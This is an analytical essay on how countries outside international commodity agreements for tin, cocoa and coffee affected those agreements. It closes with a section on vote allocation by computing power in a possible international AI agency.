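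Governments concluded a new cocoa agreement on 25 July 1986, and it took effect on 20 January 1987. The United Nations' *International Cocoa Agreement, 1986* (1986) lists Côte d'Ivoire among the participants, but the United States stayed out. The new agreement is thus a test of what changes when the largest producer joins. Erbynn said in July 1987 that the agreement could pay for a full 250,000-tonne stock from its own resources, which the 1980 agreement could never do.

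But the surplus had returned, and the *Economic Review* reported forecasts of a third successive one in 1986/87, with a world crop of about 1.9 million tonnes. Malaysia expected to harvest 150,000 tonnes, twice as much as five years before. Côte d'Ivoire's share of world output had risen to 29 percent by 1987, which implies a crop of between 550,000 and 600,000 tonnes, compared with 412,000 in 1980/81.

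### Price support breaks down in 1988

In January 1988 the members agreed to resume buying for the stock, and cocoa rose to $1,902 a tonne in New York, or about 86 cents a pound. Some dealers had expected the decision, and others doubted that buying would begin soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Agreement to Support Price of Cocoa Gives Lift to Futures*.

By March the stock was full. If it had started with the 100,000 tonnes left over from 1982, the manager had bought another 150,000 tonnes under the new agreement. The stock now held as much cocoa as the negotiators of 1980 had planned for, and the largest producer was in the new agreement, but the manager still had not removed enough cocoa from the market to hold the price.

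The members also had a plan for producers to keep another 120,000 tonnes off the market, but they could not start it without agreeing on the price to defend. The Los Angeles Times' *Cocoa Prices Fall to 12-Year Low* reported that they had still not agreed after two weeks of talks in September, and that cocoa in London fell to £764 a tonne ($1,280). The newspaper attributed the glut mainly to new planting and to a saturated market in rich countries, where filled chocolate bars were becoming more popular than solid ones.

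Côte d'Ivoire had also stopped paying. By late summer it owed about $48 million in levies, and other producers were reluctant to pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Price Support Pact Shaky--Cocoa Skids*. If the levy was still two cents a pound, the rate the council had set for October 1982, the debt equaled the levy on about 1.1 million tonnes, or nearly two years of Ivorian output. The agreement had been in force for 19 months, so at that rate the country would have paid little or nothing since it joined.

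A member in arrears could cost the fund more than a non-member. In 1981 the fund was losing about $2.7 million a year in levies on cocoa traded between Côte d'Ivoire and the United States, or twice that at the higher rate. The loss was limited to this trade because importing members collected the levy on the Ivorian cocoa they bought. The arrears came to about nine times the annual loss at the higher rate. They did not stop the manager from filling the stock, but they left the council with less money to store the cocoa or pay for anything further.

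Just before the September talks, the Ivorian agriculture minister, Denis Bra Kanon, told other producers he did not believe the cocoa organisation would survive. The price in New York dropped to $1,220 a tonne, 36 percent lower than in January.

In 1987 and 1988, Côte d'Ivoire tried to raise the price of cocoa alone, as it had in 1979–80. President Félix Houphouët-Boigny imposed an embargo on cocoa sales in 1987 after a bumper crop, according to a later article on NorvanReports, a Ghanaian news site. The country was still withholding beans in the late summer of 1988. A magazine article from Inter-réseaux, a rural development network, attributes the policy's failure to Côte d'Ivoire's market share of only about 30 percent.

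The formula for residual demand supports that explanation. Using the short-run elasticities from the earlier example, 0.3 for world demand and 0.1 for outside supply, a country with 30 percent of the market faces a demand elasticity of about 1.2. It would have to withhold 12 percent of its cocoa to raise the price by 10 percent, so its revenue would fall even before other countries had time to plant more trees. It would then have to store the withheld cocoa or sell it later, which would push the price down again.

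The test is imperfect because by 1988 the market had absorbed several more years of surplus and the United States was still outside the agreement. The agreement might have lasted longer with a smaller surplus, and the stock might have filled sooner without Côte d'Ivoire as a member. But joining did not limit Côte d'Ivoire's crop, ensure that it paid its levies or stop it from selling on its own terms. Its entry also brought into the council a government that had refused the previous treaty rather than accept a falling floor price, when the council could not act without agreeing on that price.

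## What large consumers did to agreements by staying out

A large consumer outside an agreement may hold reserves much bigger than the buffer stock, or admit shipments that break the members' export quotas. Its absence also leaves the other importers to bargain with producers without it. However, a country that only buys the commodity does not add to the surplus the agreement has to remove, and in cocoa the levies lost because the United States stayed out would have bought very little.

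A consumer's gain from staying out depends on how the agreement works. If a buffer stock raises the world price, importers outside the agreement pay that price too, and save only the contribution they would have made as members. If quotas limit only exports to members, importers outside the agreement may be able to buy the surplus at a discount.

### The American tin stockpile

The United States began stockpiling tin just before the Second World War and bought much more during the Korean War. By 1955 it held about 350,000 tonnes, enough for two years of world consumption and 14 times the size of the first tin agreement's buffer stock. Mallory considers this far more than the country could have needed for strategic purposes.

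The United States stayed out of the first tin agreement partly because it did not want other governments to restrict what it did with its own stockpile. A State Department official gave two more reasons, according to *The Fifth International Tin Agreement*, a 1976 report by the General Accounting Office, the auditor for Congress. The government preferred to rely on markets, and the steel industry, the main user of tin, thought the agreements favoured producers. The United States bought 27 percent of the world's tin in 1974, but it had almost four years' supply in store, so it had little need for a council to protect it from shortages.

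In 1962 the United States began selling the tin it no longer needed. It consulted the International Tin Council but made its own decisions, and in late 1962 it was selling while the council's buffer stock was buying. In 1966 it agreed in principle to moderate its sales when the council was supporting the price. Two years later it stopped commercial sales, which State Department officials attributed to a personal appeal by Bolivia's president. The suspension lasted until 1973. The Treasury estimated that holding unsold tin cost about $4.8 million a year for every 10,000 long tons (a long ton is slightly heavier than a tonne).

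When tin prices soared in 1973 and 1974, the United States sold about 43,000 long tons from its stockpile, while the agreement's buffer stock sold only about 12,000. University researchers working for the Treasury concluded that American stockpile transactions had done far more than the agreement to steady prices. A reserve held outside the agreement could thus help consumers when the buffer stock manager had little tin left to sell. Producers objected to the American stockpile because its sales could also hold prices down, and they had no vote on when those sales took place.

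The United States joined the fifth agreement in 1976, mainly to improve relations with developing countries, but it kept control of its own stockpile. It maintained that members did not have to coordinate their sales with the buffer stock, and it did not intend to contribute to the buffer stock. GAO estimated that a contribution based on U.S. votes would have cost more than $33 million. At GAO's valuation of the stockpile, that equaled about 4,500 long tons, while the United States held more than 166,000 long tons beyond its strategic needs.

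The United States' refusal to join the sixth tin agreement also cost the council little money directly. The country had 26.9 percent of the consumption listed in the treaty, so its share of the consumers' half of the normal stock would have been worth about 4,000 tonnes of tin, or 5,000 at the highest rate the treaty allowed during provisional operation. The buffer stock manager bought about that much every month in 1982.

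### Stockpile sales before the tin collapse

The United States sold about 13,000 tonnes of tin between 1981 and 1983. If it had sold none, and the International Tin Council's buffer stock manager had been able to buy that much less, the council would have held about 11 percent less than the 120,819 tonnes it had when it failed. At the average London price in 1982, 13,000 tonnes cost about £95 million, roughly a tenth of the council's eventual gross liabilities.

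Sales from the American stockpile then almost stopped, falling to 365 tonnes in 1984 and 375 in 1985, far less than Brazil's exports or the smuggled tin. The stockpile therefore added to the surplus early in the crisis but hardly at all in those two years, when the council was running out of money.

The early sales may have done more harm indirectly. Mallory describes Malaysia's secret buying in 1981 as a response to large American sales. That buying helped push the council's floor price too high. But Malaysia had its own reasons for wanting a higher price range, so the United States is only partly responsible. Some of the sales also took place before July 1982, while the United States was still a member.

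The unsold tin was a further threat to the market. The International Tin Association reports that the US government sold an average of around 8,000 tonnes a year in the 1990s and 2000s until it suspended sales in August 2008, and that it had 4,020 tonnes left in 2012. These figures imply that the United States still had roughly 150,000 tonnes in 1990, more than the council had left over in 1985. Fear of future sales may have discouraged traders from holding tin, though American sales in 1984 and 1985 were so small that traders had little reason to expect a sudden large increase.

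### Why coffee quotas needed importers

The coffee agreements had no international buffer stock, so they depended less on money from consuming countries than on those countries' customs officers, who had to turn away coffee shipped outside the quotas.

Foli (1995) explains in *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* that the 1962 agreement left a gap in this system. The agreement exempted exports to countries where people drank little coffee, in the hope that low prices would attract new drinkers. Exporters shipped large amounts to these countries, and traders redirected some of it to the United States and other established markets, where it became known as "tourist coffee". Until October 1964, members did not have to turn away coffee that lacked a certificate of origin. Some exporters then used invalid certificates, arguing that the agreement did not require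 valid ones.

African producers defended such evasion by arguing that their quotas, based on past exports, gave them too little room to grow. When Brazil exported less than expected in 1963, they asked for larger quotas, but the International Coffee Organization (ICO), which ran the agreement, refused.

In the 1980s, the quotas again covered only exports to importing members, so exporters could sell coffee cheaply to non-members without breaking a quota. Sending that coffee on to a member was a breach. UNCTAD's *Recent Trends on the World Coffee Market* (1995) puts non-members' imports at 12 to 13 million 60-kilogram bags a year in the late 1980s and early 1990s, or 14 to 15 percent of the world total.

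This total includes more than 2 million bags for Canada, but *Impact of the International Coffee Agreement's Export Quota System* (Akiyama and Varangis, 1989) treats Canada as an importing member in its model of the coffee market. Without Canada, the total is about 10 million bags. Algeria and the Soviet Union were among the larger buyers.

No consistent record exists of what non-members paid. Akiyama and Varangis report that some exporters with large stocks gave discounts of as much as 50 percent, and that many of the deals involved barter. The ICO's average price in 1988 was $1.16 a pound, or about $153 a bag. If coffee sold to a non-member for half that, a trader who diverted it to a member country could gain up to about $77 a bag before freight and other costs.

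The 1983 agreement had penalties for exporters that exceeded their quotas. After a first or second offence, the ICO could reduce an exporter's later quotas by 110 percent of the excess, and after a third it could also suspend the country's votes. But Foli found that the ICO failed to impose these penalties.

American participation mattered a great deal because the United States normally imported around 20 million bags of coffee a year. The U.S. Code's *Importation of coffee under International Coffee Agreement, 1983; Presidential powers and duties* let the president limit imports from countries outside the ICO until October 1989. If the United States had stayed out, the share of world imports outside the quotas would have risen from about a seventh to more than a third. Exporters could have legally sold far more coffee without a quota, and traders would have had much more of it to divert.

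### Discount coffee and the breakdown of 1989

Non-members gave exporters somewhere to sell their surplus, which took some pressure off the quotas. An exporter that had filled its quota could sell another bag of coffee to a non-member for $77 instead of paying to store it. But American buyers could see non-members paying much less for similar coffee, and the United States demanded an end to these discounted sales.

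American officials proposed a universal quota that would also cover exports to non-members. Bohman and Jarvis (1990) modelled the effect of such reforms and found that many exporters should oppose them unless they received a large share of the non-member market.

An exporter that sells 300,000 bags to non-members at half the member price would need to sell them 150,000 bags to earn the same amount under a universal quota with one price for everyone. If its discount had been only 20 percent, it would need to sell them 240,000. Non-members would also buy less coffee at the full price, so exporters would have fewer sales to divide.

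Bohman and Jarvis concluded that the quota system would probably survive only if members accepted the discounts. Negotiators would anger the United States by allowing discounts, but could lose exporters' support for the agreement by banning them.

The importing members' second complaint was that the quotas did not adjust to demand for high-quality "gourmet" coffee, whose U.S. retail sales rose from $210 million in 1983 to an estimated $675 million in 1989. Climate largely determines which beans a country can grow, so fixed national quotas also fixed much of the mix of beans reaching importers. The ICO changed quotas in response to an average price that included cheaper beans, so a shortage of gourmet coffee did not necessarily lead it to allow more exports.

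Coffee producers and consumers met in November 1988, April 1989 and June 1989 without agreeing on reforms. *Operation of the Trade Agreements Program* (1990), the U.S. International Trade Commission's annual report, describes the main positions. The United States wanted to end discount sales and get the types of coffee its importers needed. Brazil, the largest producer, wanted to keep the old terms but accepted tighter controls on shipments to non-members.

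On 3 July 1989 the members suspended the quotas. Agriculture Department officials blamed disagreements over discount sales, exporters' market shares and the supply of different types of coffee. Discount sales were therefore a central cause of the breakdown, but Brazil's position suggests that the members could have agreed on stricter policing more easily than on how to divide the market.

The surplus had also become too large for the non-member market to absorb. Stocks in producing countries rose from 47.7 million bags at the start of the 1987/88 coffee year to 63.9 million a year later. This increase of 16.2 million bags was more than non-members bought in a year.

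Once the quotas ended, much of the coffee that exporters had kept at home moved to importing countries. Stocks there nearly doubled in a year, from 10.6 million to 19.7 million bags, although consumption had not risen. The extra supply helped push the ICO's average price down from $1.14 a pound in October 1988 to 61 cents in October 1989.

### The American case against price support

By 1990 the United States had not joined any of the four cocoa agreements (1972, 1975, 1980 and 1986). According to USITC, this was mainly because the government believed that buffer stocks generally did not work, that these agreements had too little money, and that their price ranges were unrealistic.

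The American objection to high prices fits the later cocoa agreements better than the first two, whose price ranges were so low that they had little effect. In April 1990 the 1986 agreement still required its manager to buy cocoa at about 87 cents a pound, although the price had fallen to about 55 cents in 1988 and the buffer stock was full. On that evidence, the Americans had good reason to consider the range unrealistic.

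In a speech to the United Nations in September 1975, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger warned that stabilising prices could require severe limits on production or exports, extremely expensive buffer stocks, or prices high enough to encourage substitutes and hurt producers in the long run. The tin and cocoa agreements later ran into most of these problems.

The United States preferred to help developing countries directly when their export earnings fell. It proposed larger loans through the International Monetary Fund, which expanded its lending for this purpose in 1976. Such loans do not raise the commodity's price, so producers outside an agreement do not profit from them through higher prices, and importers do not have to police quotas. But borrowers have to repay the loans, so they suit a temporary fall in earnings better than a lasting one.

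Experience with coffee only partly supports the American case. Akiyama and Varangis found that quotas kept a floor under the price from October 1980 to February 1986, so price support could work for several years. But their simulations indicate that the quotas reduced real export revenues for most producing countries, while Brazil and Colombia gained. Those two lost little by accepting a quota because they had large market shares, whereas a small exporter could have earned more by expanding.

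American policy also did not always follow a general preference for markets. Many in the Eisenhower administration opposed a long-term coffee agreement on principle, but the Kennedy administration supported one because it feared that economic failure in Latin America would help spread communism. American coffee companies also backed the 1962 agreement because they feared that instability would interrupt their supplies. According to GAO's *Coffee* (1977), the United States joined the first three agreements mainly to steady prices and the export income of developing producers.

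### Did American membership make agreements last?

The agreements with the United States as a member did not consistently last longer than those without it.

| Agreement | United States | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tin, first to fourth (1956–76) | Outside | Price fell below the floor only briefly, in 1958 |
| Tin, fifth (1976–82) | Member | Ran its course amid growing conflict |
| Tin, sixth (1982–89) | Outside | Council became insolvent in 1985 |
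| Coffee, 1962 and 1968 | Member | Members let quotas lapse in 1972 |
| Coffee, 1976 and 1983 | Member | Quotas in force 1980–86 and 1987–89 |
| Cocoa, 1972 and 1975 | Outside | Price ranges too low to have much effect |
| Cocoa, 1980 | Outside | Money ran out in 1982 |
| Cocoa, 1986 | Outside | Stock was full by March 1988 |

The coffee agreement is the best evidence that American membership helped, because its quotas held up the price for more than five years and depended on the largest importer to enforce them. But the agreement also covered an unusually large share of the market, nearly 95 percent of world trade according to a statement at a 1983 Senate Finance Committee hearing, whereas the tin council covered only about half of world production by 1984. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of American membership from the effect of having almost all the exporters as members.

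Membership also let the United States demand changes. The United States delayed final approval of the 1968 coffee agreement until 1970 because Brazil did not tax instant coffee exports, which gave Brazilian processors an advantage over American ones. Members added a rule against such discrimination to keep the United States in the agreement.

After frost destroyed much of Brazil's coffee crop in 1975, American negotiators wanted the next agreement to encourage production and the release of stocks. The agreement based up to 30 percent of the total quota on the stocks each exporter held. According to Foli, this rewarded overproduction and helped create the surplus that exporters later sold cheaply to non-members. The United States had supported the agreement, but in 1989 these cheap sales were one of its main complaints.

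American membership in the tin agreement brought in more of the world's consumption but also more conflict. Membership did not prevent the council from mistakenly raising its price range in late 1981. Even if the United States had stayed, it could not have forced the council to lower the floor price in 1985, because Malaysia could still have blocked a cut.

A large member could also fail to pay. The United States still belonged to the sugar agreement in the late 1980s, when the treaty no longer controlled prices. It lost its vote in November 1988 because it had not paid its full contribution to the budget.

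The United States left the ICO in October 1993, saying, "We simply do not have the support at home". It had paid about 19 percent of the organisation's budget, but the quotas had ended four years earlier, so its departure did not break a price agreement. Producers had just formed an association and agreed to hold back some of their exports. Between October 1993 and May 1994, the price of coffee rose from less than 70 cents a pound to more than a dollar, although importers were not enforcing a quota.

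## Attempts to restrain outsiders or bring them in

Like the coffee agreements, the cocoa treaties relied on border checks by importing members. These checks were used first to limit imports of cocoa grown in non-member countries and later to collect a levy on it. After the International Tin Council failed, tin producers asked Brazil and China to follow export quotas without joining their association, and later invited them to join.

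### The 1975 limit on cocoa from non-members

Article 55 of the 1975 cocoa treaty limited each member's yearly cocoa imports from non-members to its average for 1970 to 1972. The limit halved if the price fell below the agreement's minimum. These limits stopped outsiders from replacing the cocoa that exporting members held back under their quotas. If a member imported too much, the excess came off its limit for the next year, and after a second breach the council could suspend its votes.

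The limit had several gaps. It did not apply when the price was above the agreement's maximum, and it exempted some earlier contracts. It covered only beans and products made entirely from them, unless the council added others. A factory in a non-member country could therefore turn outsiders' beans into chocolate and sell it to members. Cocoa smuggled into a member country could also pass as that country's own.

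The limit probably had little effect. Cocoa prices in the late 1970s were too high for the agreement to do much. Côte d'Ivoire was then a member, so the clause threatened mainly smaller exporters.

Trade law allowed commodity agreements to limit imports from non-members under certain conditions. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war trade treaty, generally bans import quotas and discrimination between its members. Article XX(h) makes an exception for measures required by a commodity agreement, provided that the agreement or its criteria have been submitted to GATT members and they have not disapproved. Under the cocoa treaty, a member's earlier promises to a non-member took priority over the limit if the two conflicted, but the member had to try to reconcile them.

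The 1980 treaty dropped the limit, probably because it also dropped the export quotas that the limit protected. Keeping the limit might not have hurt Côte d'Ivoire much. When the treaty took effect, non-members accounted for about 28 percent of the listed exports and 38 percent of the listed imports, so non-member importers could have bought all the cocoa that non-member exporters sold. Traders would have had to pay for some longer voyages and find suitable grades of bean, but Côte d'Ivoire could still have sold its crop.

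The 1975 treaty was also meant to disadvantage consumers outside the agreement. When the price was above the maximum, exporting members had to give preference to buyers in member countries and, "where possible", try to limit exports to non-members. The United States still had more than a fifth of the imports listed in the next treaty, so the preference does not seem to have cut off its supplies.

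### Equal terms, the levy and border documents

Article 51 of the 1980 treaty, which also appears in the United Nations text, barred members from selling to non-members on better terms than they offered importing members at the same time. Importing members could not buy from non-members on better terms than they would accept from exporting members. The 1975 treaty had the same rule.

The cocoa agreement's rule requiring equal terms for members and non-members was hard to police, because the terms of a sale include credit, freight and quality as well as price, and the rule allowed for "normal trade practices". A member that suspected a breach had to ask for consultations or complain to the council. The rule also mattered less than it would have in coffee, where exporters sold their surplus cheaply to non-members. Without quotas, cocoa exporters could sell as much as they liked to members,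 so they had less reason to offer discounts elsewhere. The rule also didn't limit how much non-members could buy or sell.

The levy in Article 35, which members also charged on cocoa they imported from non-members, was more effective. To stop traders from avoiding it by shipping cocoa through a third country, the treaty treated any cocoa arriving from a non-member as originating there unless the importer proved that it came from a member.

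Sales to the United States escaped the levy, but members could still have collected up to 70 percent of the levy due on the Ivorian crop, minus the share due on sales to Spain, Japan and other non-members. However, the levy was only about 1 percent of the price, so it gave Côte d'Ivoire no reason to produce less.

Article 43 required members to check an approved document for every shipment they exported or imported, including cocoa from non-members. Under the 1975 treaty, these checks had also enforced the quotas, because the council could not issue documents for exports above the authorised amount. Under the 1980 treaty, they mainly recorded the trade and showed whether someone had paid the levy. A shipment between two non-members needed no document. The council could suspend the checks by a special vote.

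The 1980 treaty reserved one benefit for members by requiring the buffer stock manager to give sellers in exporting member countries the first chance to sell to him. But if his purchases raised the world price, Ivorian exporters received the higher price too.

### Brazil and China follow the tin quotas from outside

In March 1987 the Association of Tin Producing Countries (ATPC) introduced export quotas, which it reviewed every year. It wanted to reduce stocks from about 73,000 tonnes to 20,000, which it considered a normal level. Its members were Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Australia, Nigeria, Zaire and Bolivia, which had refused to join the Sixth Tin Agreement. Brazil and China did not join the association but agreed to limit their exports, according to UNCTAD's *Market Situation and Outlook for Tin, 1994* (1995).

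At first the results looked good. Stocks fell to 33,200 tonnes by the start of the quota period that ended in February 1990. The monthly average price rose from $5,485 a tonne in June 1986 to $10,297 in April 1989.

The quotas explain only part of this recovery. The price had begun to rise nine months before they started, and analysts cited in The Northern Miner's *Tin price shows steady strength after cartel's collapse* estimated that the market was already short of tin in 1986. Low prices had closed many mines. Bolivia mined 8,129 tonnes in 1987, compared with 20,000 to 25,000 a year before the collapse. World consumption also grew, reaching 257,000 tonnes in 1989. Some quotas can hardly have restrained production. Indonesia's limit in fiscal 1989 was 31,500 tons, according to Country Studies' *Tin*, and the country mined about 31,700 tonnes in 1990.

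Brazil and China were meanwhile expanding tin production rapidly. Brazil's output peaked at almost 55,000 tonnes in 1989, and China's more than doubled from 22,000 tonnes in 1985 to 46,000 in 1989. The two countries produced around 40 percent of the world's tin in 1989, up from about 10 percent in 1980.

Stocks had climbed back to 45,000 tonnes by October 1990. The average price fell from $8,668 a tonne in 1989 to $5,592 in 1991, and the price reached a record low of $4,375 on 4 October 1993.

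Thoburn concluded that sales from Brazil and China did much to make the quotas ineffective. That conclusion fits the rise in stocks in 1989 and 1990 better than the later slide. Between 1989 and 1992, Brazil's output fell by more than 30,000 tonnes, but world consumption fell by 35,000 tonnes, with over half of that drop in Eastern Europe. The United States also sold 21,000 tonnes from its stockpile between 1991 and 1993.

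### Brazil keeps postponing its entry

The association hoped that Brazil would join at its October 1990 meeting in Cochabamba, Bolivia. The Christian Science Monitor's *World Tin Producers Battle Glut* reported that Brazil's government said it first needed time to control illegal mining. Illegal output had reached an estimated 12,000 tons in 1989. Most of it came from Bom Futuro, an Amazon deposit where thousands of independent miners had arrived after its discovery in 1987. They reportedly traded their ore with Bolivian smugglers.

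Brazil promised instead to try to cut its 1991 output by 6 percent, the same percentage as the members, to 39,000 tons. Alfredo Rojas, who led Bolivia's association of private mining companies, doubted that the Brazilian government could control the miners. He also thought producers needed to cut output by at least 14 percent to affect the price significantly.

Brazil mined only 29,500 tonnes in 1991 and 21,700 in 1992. UNCTAD attributed the fall mainly to the government's concern about environmental damage in the Amazon. It also suggested that Paranapanema may have realised that high output was against its own interest. Wright reported in *Tin*, the Canadian government's annual review of the metal, that the company planned to halve its production in 1994 to help raise the price. Paranapanema was large enough to gain from such cuts without a treaty, but it could also reverse them. After a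 change of ownership in 1996, it planned to raise production from 12,300 to 20,000 tonnes a year.

Brazil agreed in principle to join the association in 1995. It then postponed its entry to 1996 and again to 1997, and in September 1997 it was still only an observer.

### China joins and exceeds its quota

China joined in April 1994, which raised the association's share of world mine production from 39 percent to about 64 percent. As a condition of entry, China accepted an export quota of 20,000 tonnes a year, little more than half of the 38,400 tonnes it had exported as metal and ore in 1993.

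It exceeded the quota by 10,100 tonnes in the first eight months of 1994. In September the government began requiring export licences, which local authorities issued. In 1995 it issued licences more selectively and tried to curb smuggling, but exports still reached 44,400 tonnes, 122 percent above the quota, as Wright reported in the next review. The excess of 24,400 tonnes was more than three times the 7,400-tonne cut the association had made to its total quota that year.

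*Tin*, a U.S. Geological Survey review (Carlin, 1996), gives almost the same export figure, 44,000 tonnes, but for 1994. Both dates may be right, since China was already exporting at a rate of about 45,000 tonnes a year in the first eight months of 1994.

China's government, like Brazil's, had promised to limit tin exports that came partly from miners it did not control. According to Carlin, Chinese officials complained that they could not restrain thousands of jobless farmers who had turned to mining. Tin mining required no licence, and the two large state companies together produced only about 20,000 tonnes a year.

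The table compares export limits with mine output for four members and Brazil. The limits shown for 1996 are twice those the association set for the first half of the year.

| Country | Export limit, 1995 | Mined in 1995 | Export limit, early 1996 (annual rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 30,500 | 38,400 | 36,000 |
| Brazil (non-member) | 28,500 | 19,400 | 28,300 |
| China | 20,000 | 51,600 | 25,000 |
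| Bolivia | 16,600 | 14,400 | 16,600 |
| Malaysia | 8,200 | 6,400 | 7,600 |

*Tonnes.*

Brazil easily kept to its quota in 1995 because the quota was higher than its entire mine output. Only Indonesia and China mined more than their quotas. China used about 21,000 tonnes of its tin at home in 1993, but its quota was still well below what it had left to export. In early 1996 the association gave both countries larger quotas, mainly by raising the total by about 12 percent.

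China kept within its larger quota in the first half of 1996, exporting about 10,500 tonnes. After the quotas ended, it exported 25,600 tonnes in the second half, although floods had disrupted its mines. The controls seem to have delayed some exports, but they lasted only six months.

The association had decided in September 1995 to scrap the quotas after June 1996. Thailand and Australia left at the end of 1996. Thailand had become a net importer of tin, and Australia wanted to end export controls on minerals. Malaysia, which had also become a net importer, announced in September 1997 that it would leave.

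By then, stocks had fallen to 25,000 tonnes, close to the association's target, but many observers credited the market rather than the quotas, according to Wright's review for 1996. The average price supports their view, since it barely changed in the year the quotas ended, from $2.82 a pound in 1995 to $2.80. A year later, Wright judged the scheme "largely unsuccessful" because some of the largest producers had exported far more than their quotas.

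Peru had meanwhile become another large outsider. Its output rose from about 5,000 tonnes in 1990 to 26,700 in 1996, more than Brazil's.

Producers also proposed an international study group on tin, which governments negotiated through UNCTAD in 1989. It needed countries with 70 percent of world tin trade to accept its terms, but by 1995 the countries that had accepted them accounted for only about 37 percent.

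### Would better terms have worked?

China might have complied more readily with a quota closer to its actual exports. The other members could have made some room with little sacrifice, because Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand and Zaire had quotas larger than their recent output. Their unused quotas totalled roughly 5,000 tonnes, enough to raise China's quota from 20,000 to 25,000 tonnes.

A quota of 38,400 tonnes for China, equal to its exports in 1993, would have cost the other seven members much more. To keep the 1995 total at 90,600 tonnes, they would have had to cut their combined quotas by 26 percent, from 70,600 tonnes to 52,200. At that year's average price, the difference was worth about $115 million.

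A higher price could have made up for some of this. The table compares the proposed quotas with China's actual exports in 1995, assuming the other members exported exactly their quotas. It uses the same illustrative elasticities as before: 0.3 for world demand, and for outside supply 0.1 in the short run or 0.5 in the medium run.

| | Exports (tonnes) | Short-run change in revenue | Medium-run change in revenue |
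|---|---|---|---|
| China | 44,400 → 38,400 | +22% | +11% |
| Other members | 70,600 → 52,200 | +4% | −5% |

China would have received most of the benefit, and the others would have started to lose revenue once outsiders such as Peru expanded. Indonesia would have had particular reason to object. Its costs were low and its output was growing, but a proportional cut would have reduced its quota from 30,500 tonnes to about 22,500. The deal would also have required China to control its small mines and smugglers. A larger quota for China would have made that easier, since it would have had to hold back only 6,000 tonnes instead of 24,400.

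Generous quotas could also go to the wrong country. ECLAC and UNCTAD (1989) expected Brazil's output to keep growing substantially and every other producer's to fall. If the association had given Brazil a large permanent quota based on that forecast, much of it would have gone unused by 1995, while China and Peru demanded more.

Existing members would have given up less by offering votes based on current output, but such votes also gave outsiders less reason to join. The 1980 cocoa treaty already based exporters' votes on recent exports, and Côte d'Ivoire still stayed out. The tin agreement updated members' shares each year, so Brazil's votes would have grown with its output if it had joined.

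If Brazil had joined the four producers that began the sixth agreement, its listed share would have given it about 20 votes. A share based on its 1984 exports would have given it about 150 and reduced Malaysia's votes from about 441 to 370, still enough to block a two-thirds majority. But at the 1984 price, the larger share would also have raised Brazil's contribution to a full normal buffer stock from about £2 million to £21 million, and Brazil had already given the cost of contributing as a reason for staying out.

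## Frontier computing power outside an international AI agency

No international agency yet limits advanced AI or inspects how developers train it. Most proposals for one would regulate computing power, or compute, because governments can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model might do. An agency could also divide votes by compute, as the tin and cocoa councils divided them by trade. The United States would then have most of the votes. If it stayed out, the other members would divide the same total number of votes but hold only about 28 percent of the world's compute.

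### What exists and what researchers propose

According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), by early 2025 Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada and several others had AI safety institutes or similar bodies, which evaluate advanced models. The Council of Europe had a convention on AI, and other organisations had published principles, but many of these initiatives relied on voluntary commitments or broad wording.

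One proposal is a treaty that sets a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Above the threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. A network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to monitor countries' own AI rules. A Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency by stopping countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips.

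*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stricter limits. The agreement, drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict, possibly for decades, research that might lead to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all cognitive tasks. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members.

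*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a similar limit on training and asks how countries might later relax it or withdraw.

Scher and colleagues want decision-making power to reflect geopolitical realities, but they would achieve this by choosing the council's members rather than by using a formula. Allocating votes in proportion to compute would borrow an idea from the commodity councils. Compute suits such a formula in one respect, because chips are physical things that officials can count, like tonnes of tin, but officials would first have to decide which country each chip belongs to.

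### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

The latest estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, put 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. About 18 percent is in the rest of the world.

The gap between the United States and China is growing. Using the same data, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many were less powerful.

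China's share is smaller when measured by ownership. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute by location, acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
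| Number of chips | – | about 18% |
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% |
| Performance of large clusters by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |

The last row comes from an older Epoch AI dataset that covers only large clusters of chips, so China's share did not necessarily fall from 15 to 10 percent in the following year.

The location and ownership of chips don't show who uses them. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that the country hosting a system may not be the one using it, because customers can use many of the largest systems remotely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that companies may build data centres outside their home countries. Epoch now estimates use separately, starting with five leading developers, in *Introducing the AI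 Chip Users explorer* (2026).

In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) describes how Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, bought servers from the American chipmaker Nvidia, installed them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. An agency that counted chips by location would attribute these to the countries with the data centres. Counting by owner would attribute them to Singapore, and counting by user would attribute them to China.

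A government does not necessarily control chips just because they are on its territory or belong to a company headquartered there. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) makes the same point about the AI supply chain as a whole. A host government can send inspectors to a data centre, while the owner's government may be able to order the company to stop a training run. The agency might therefore need both governments to cooperate.

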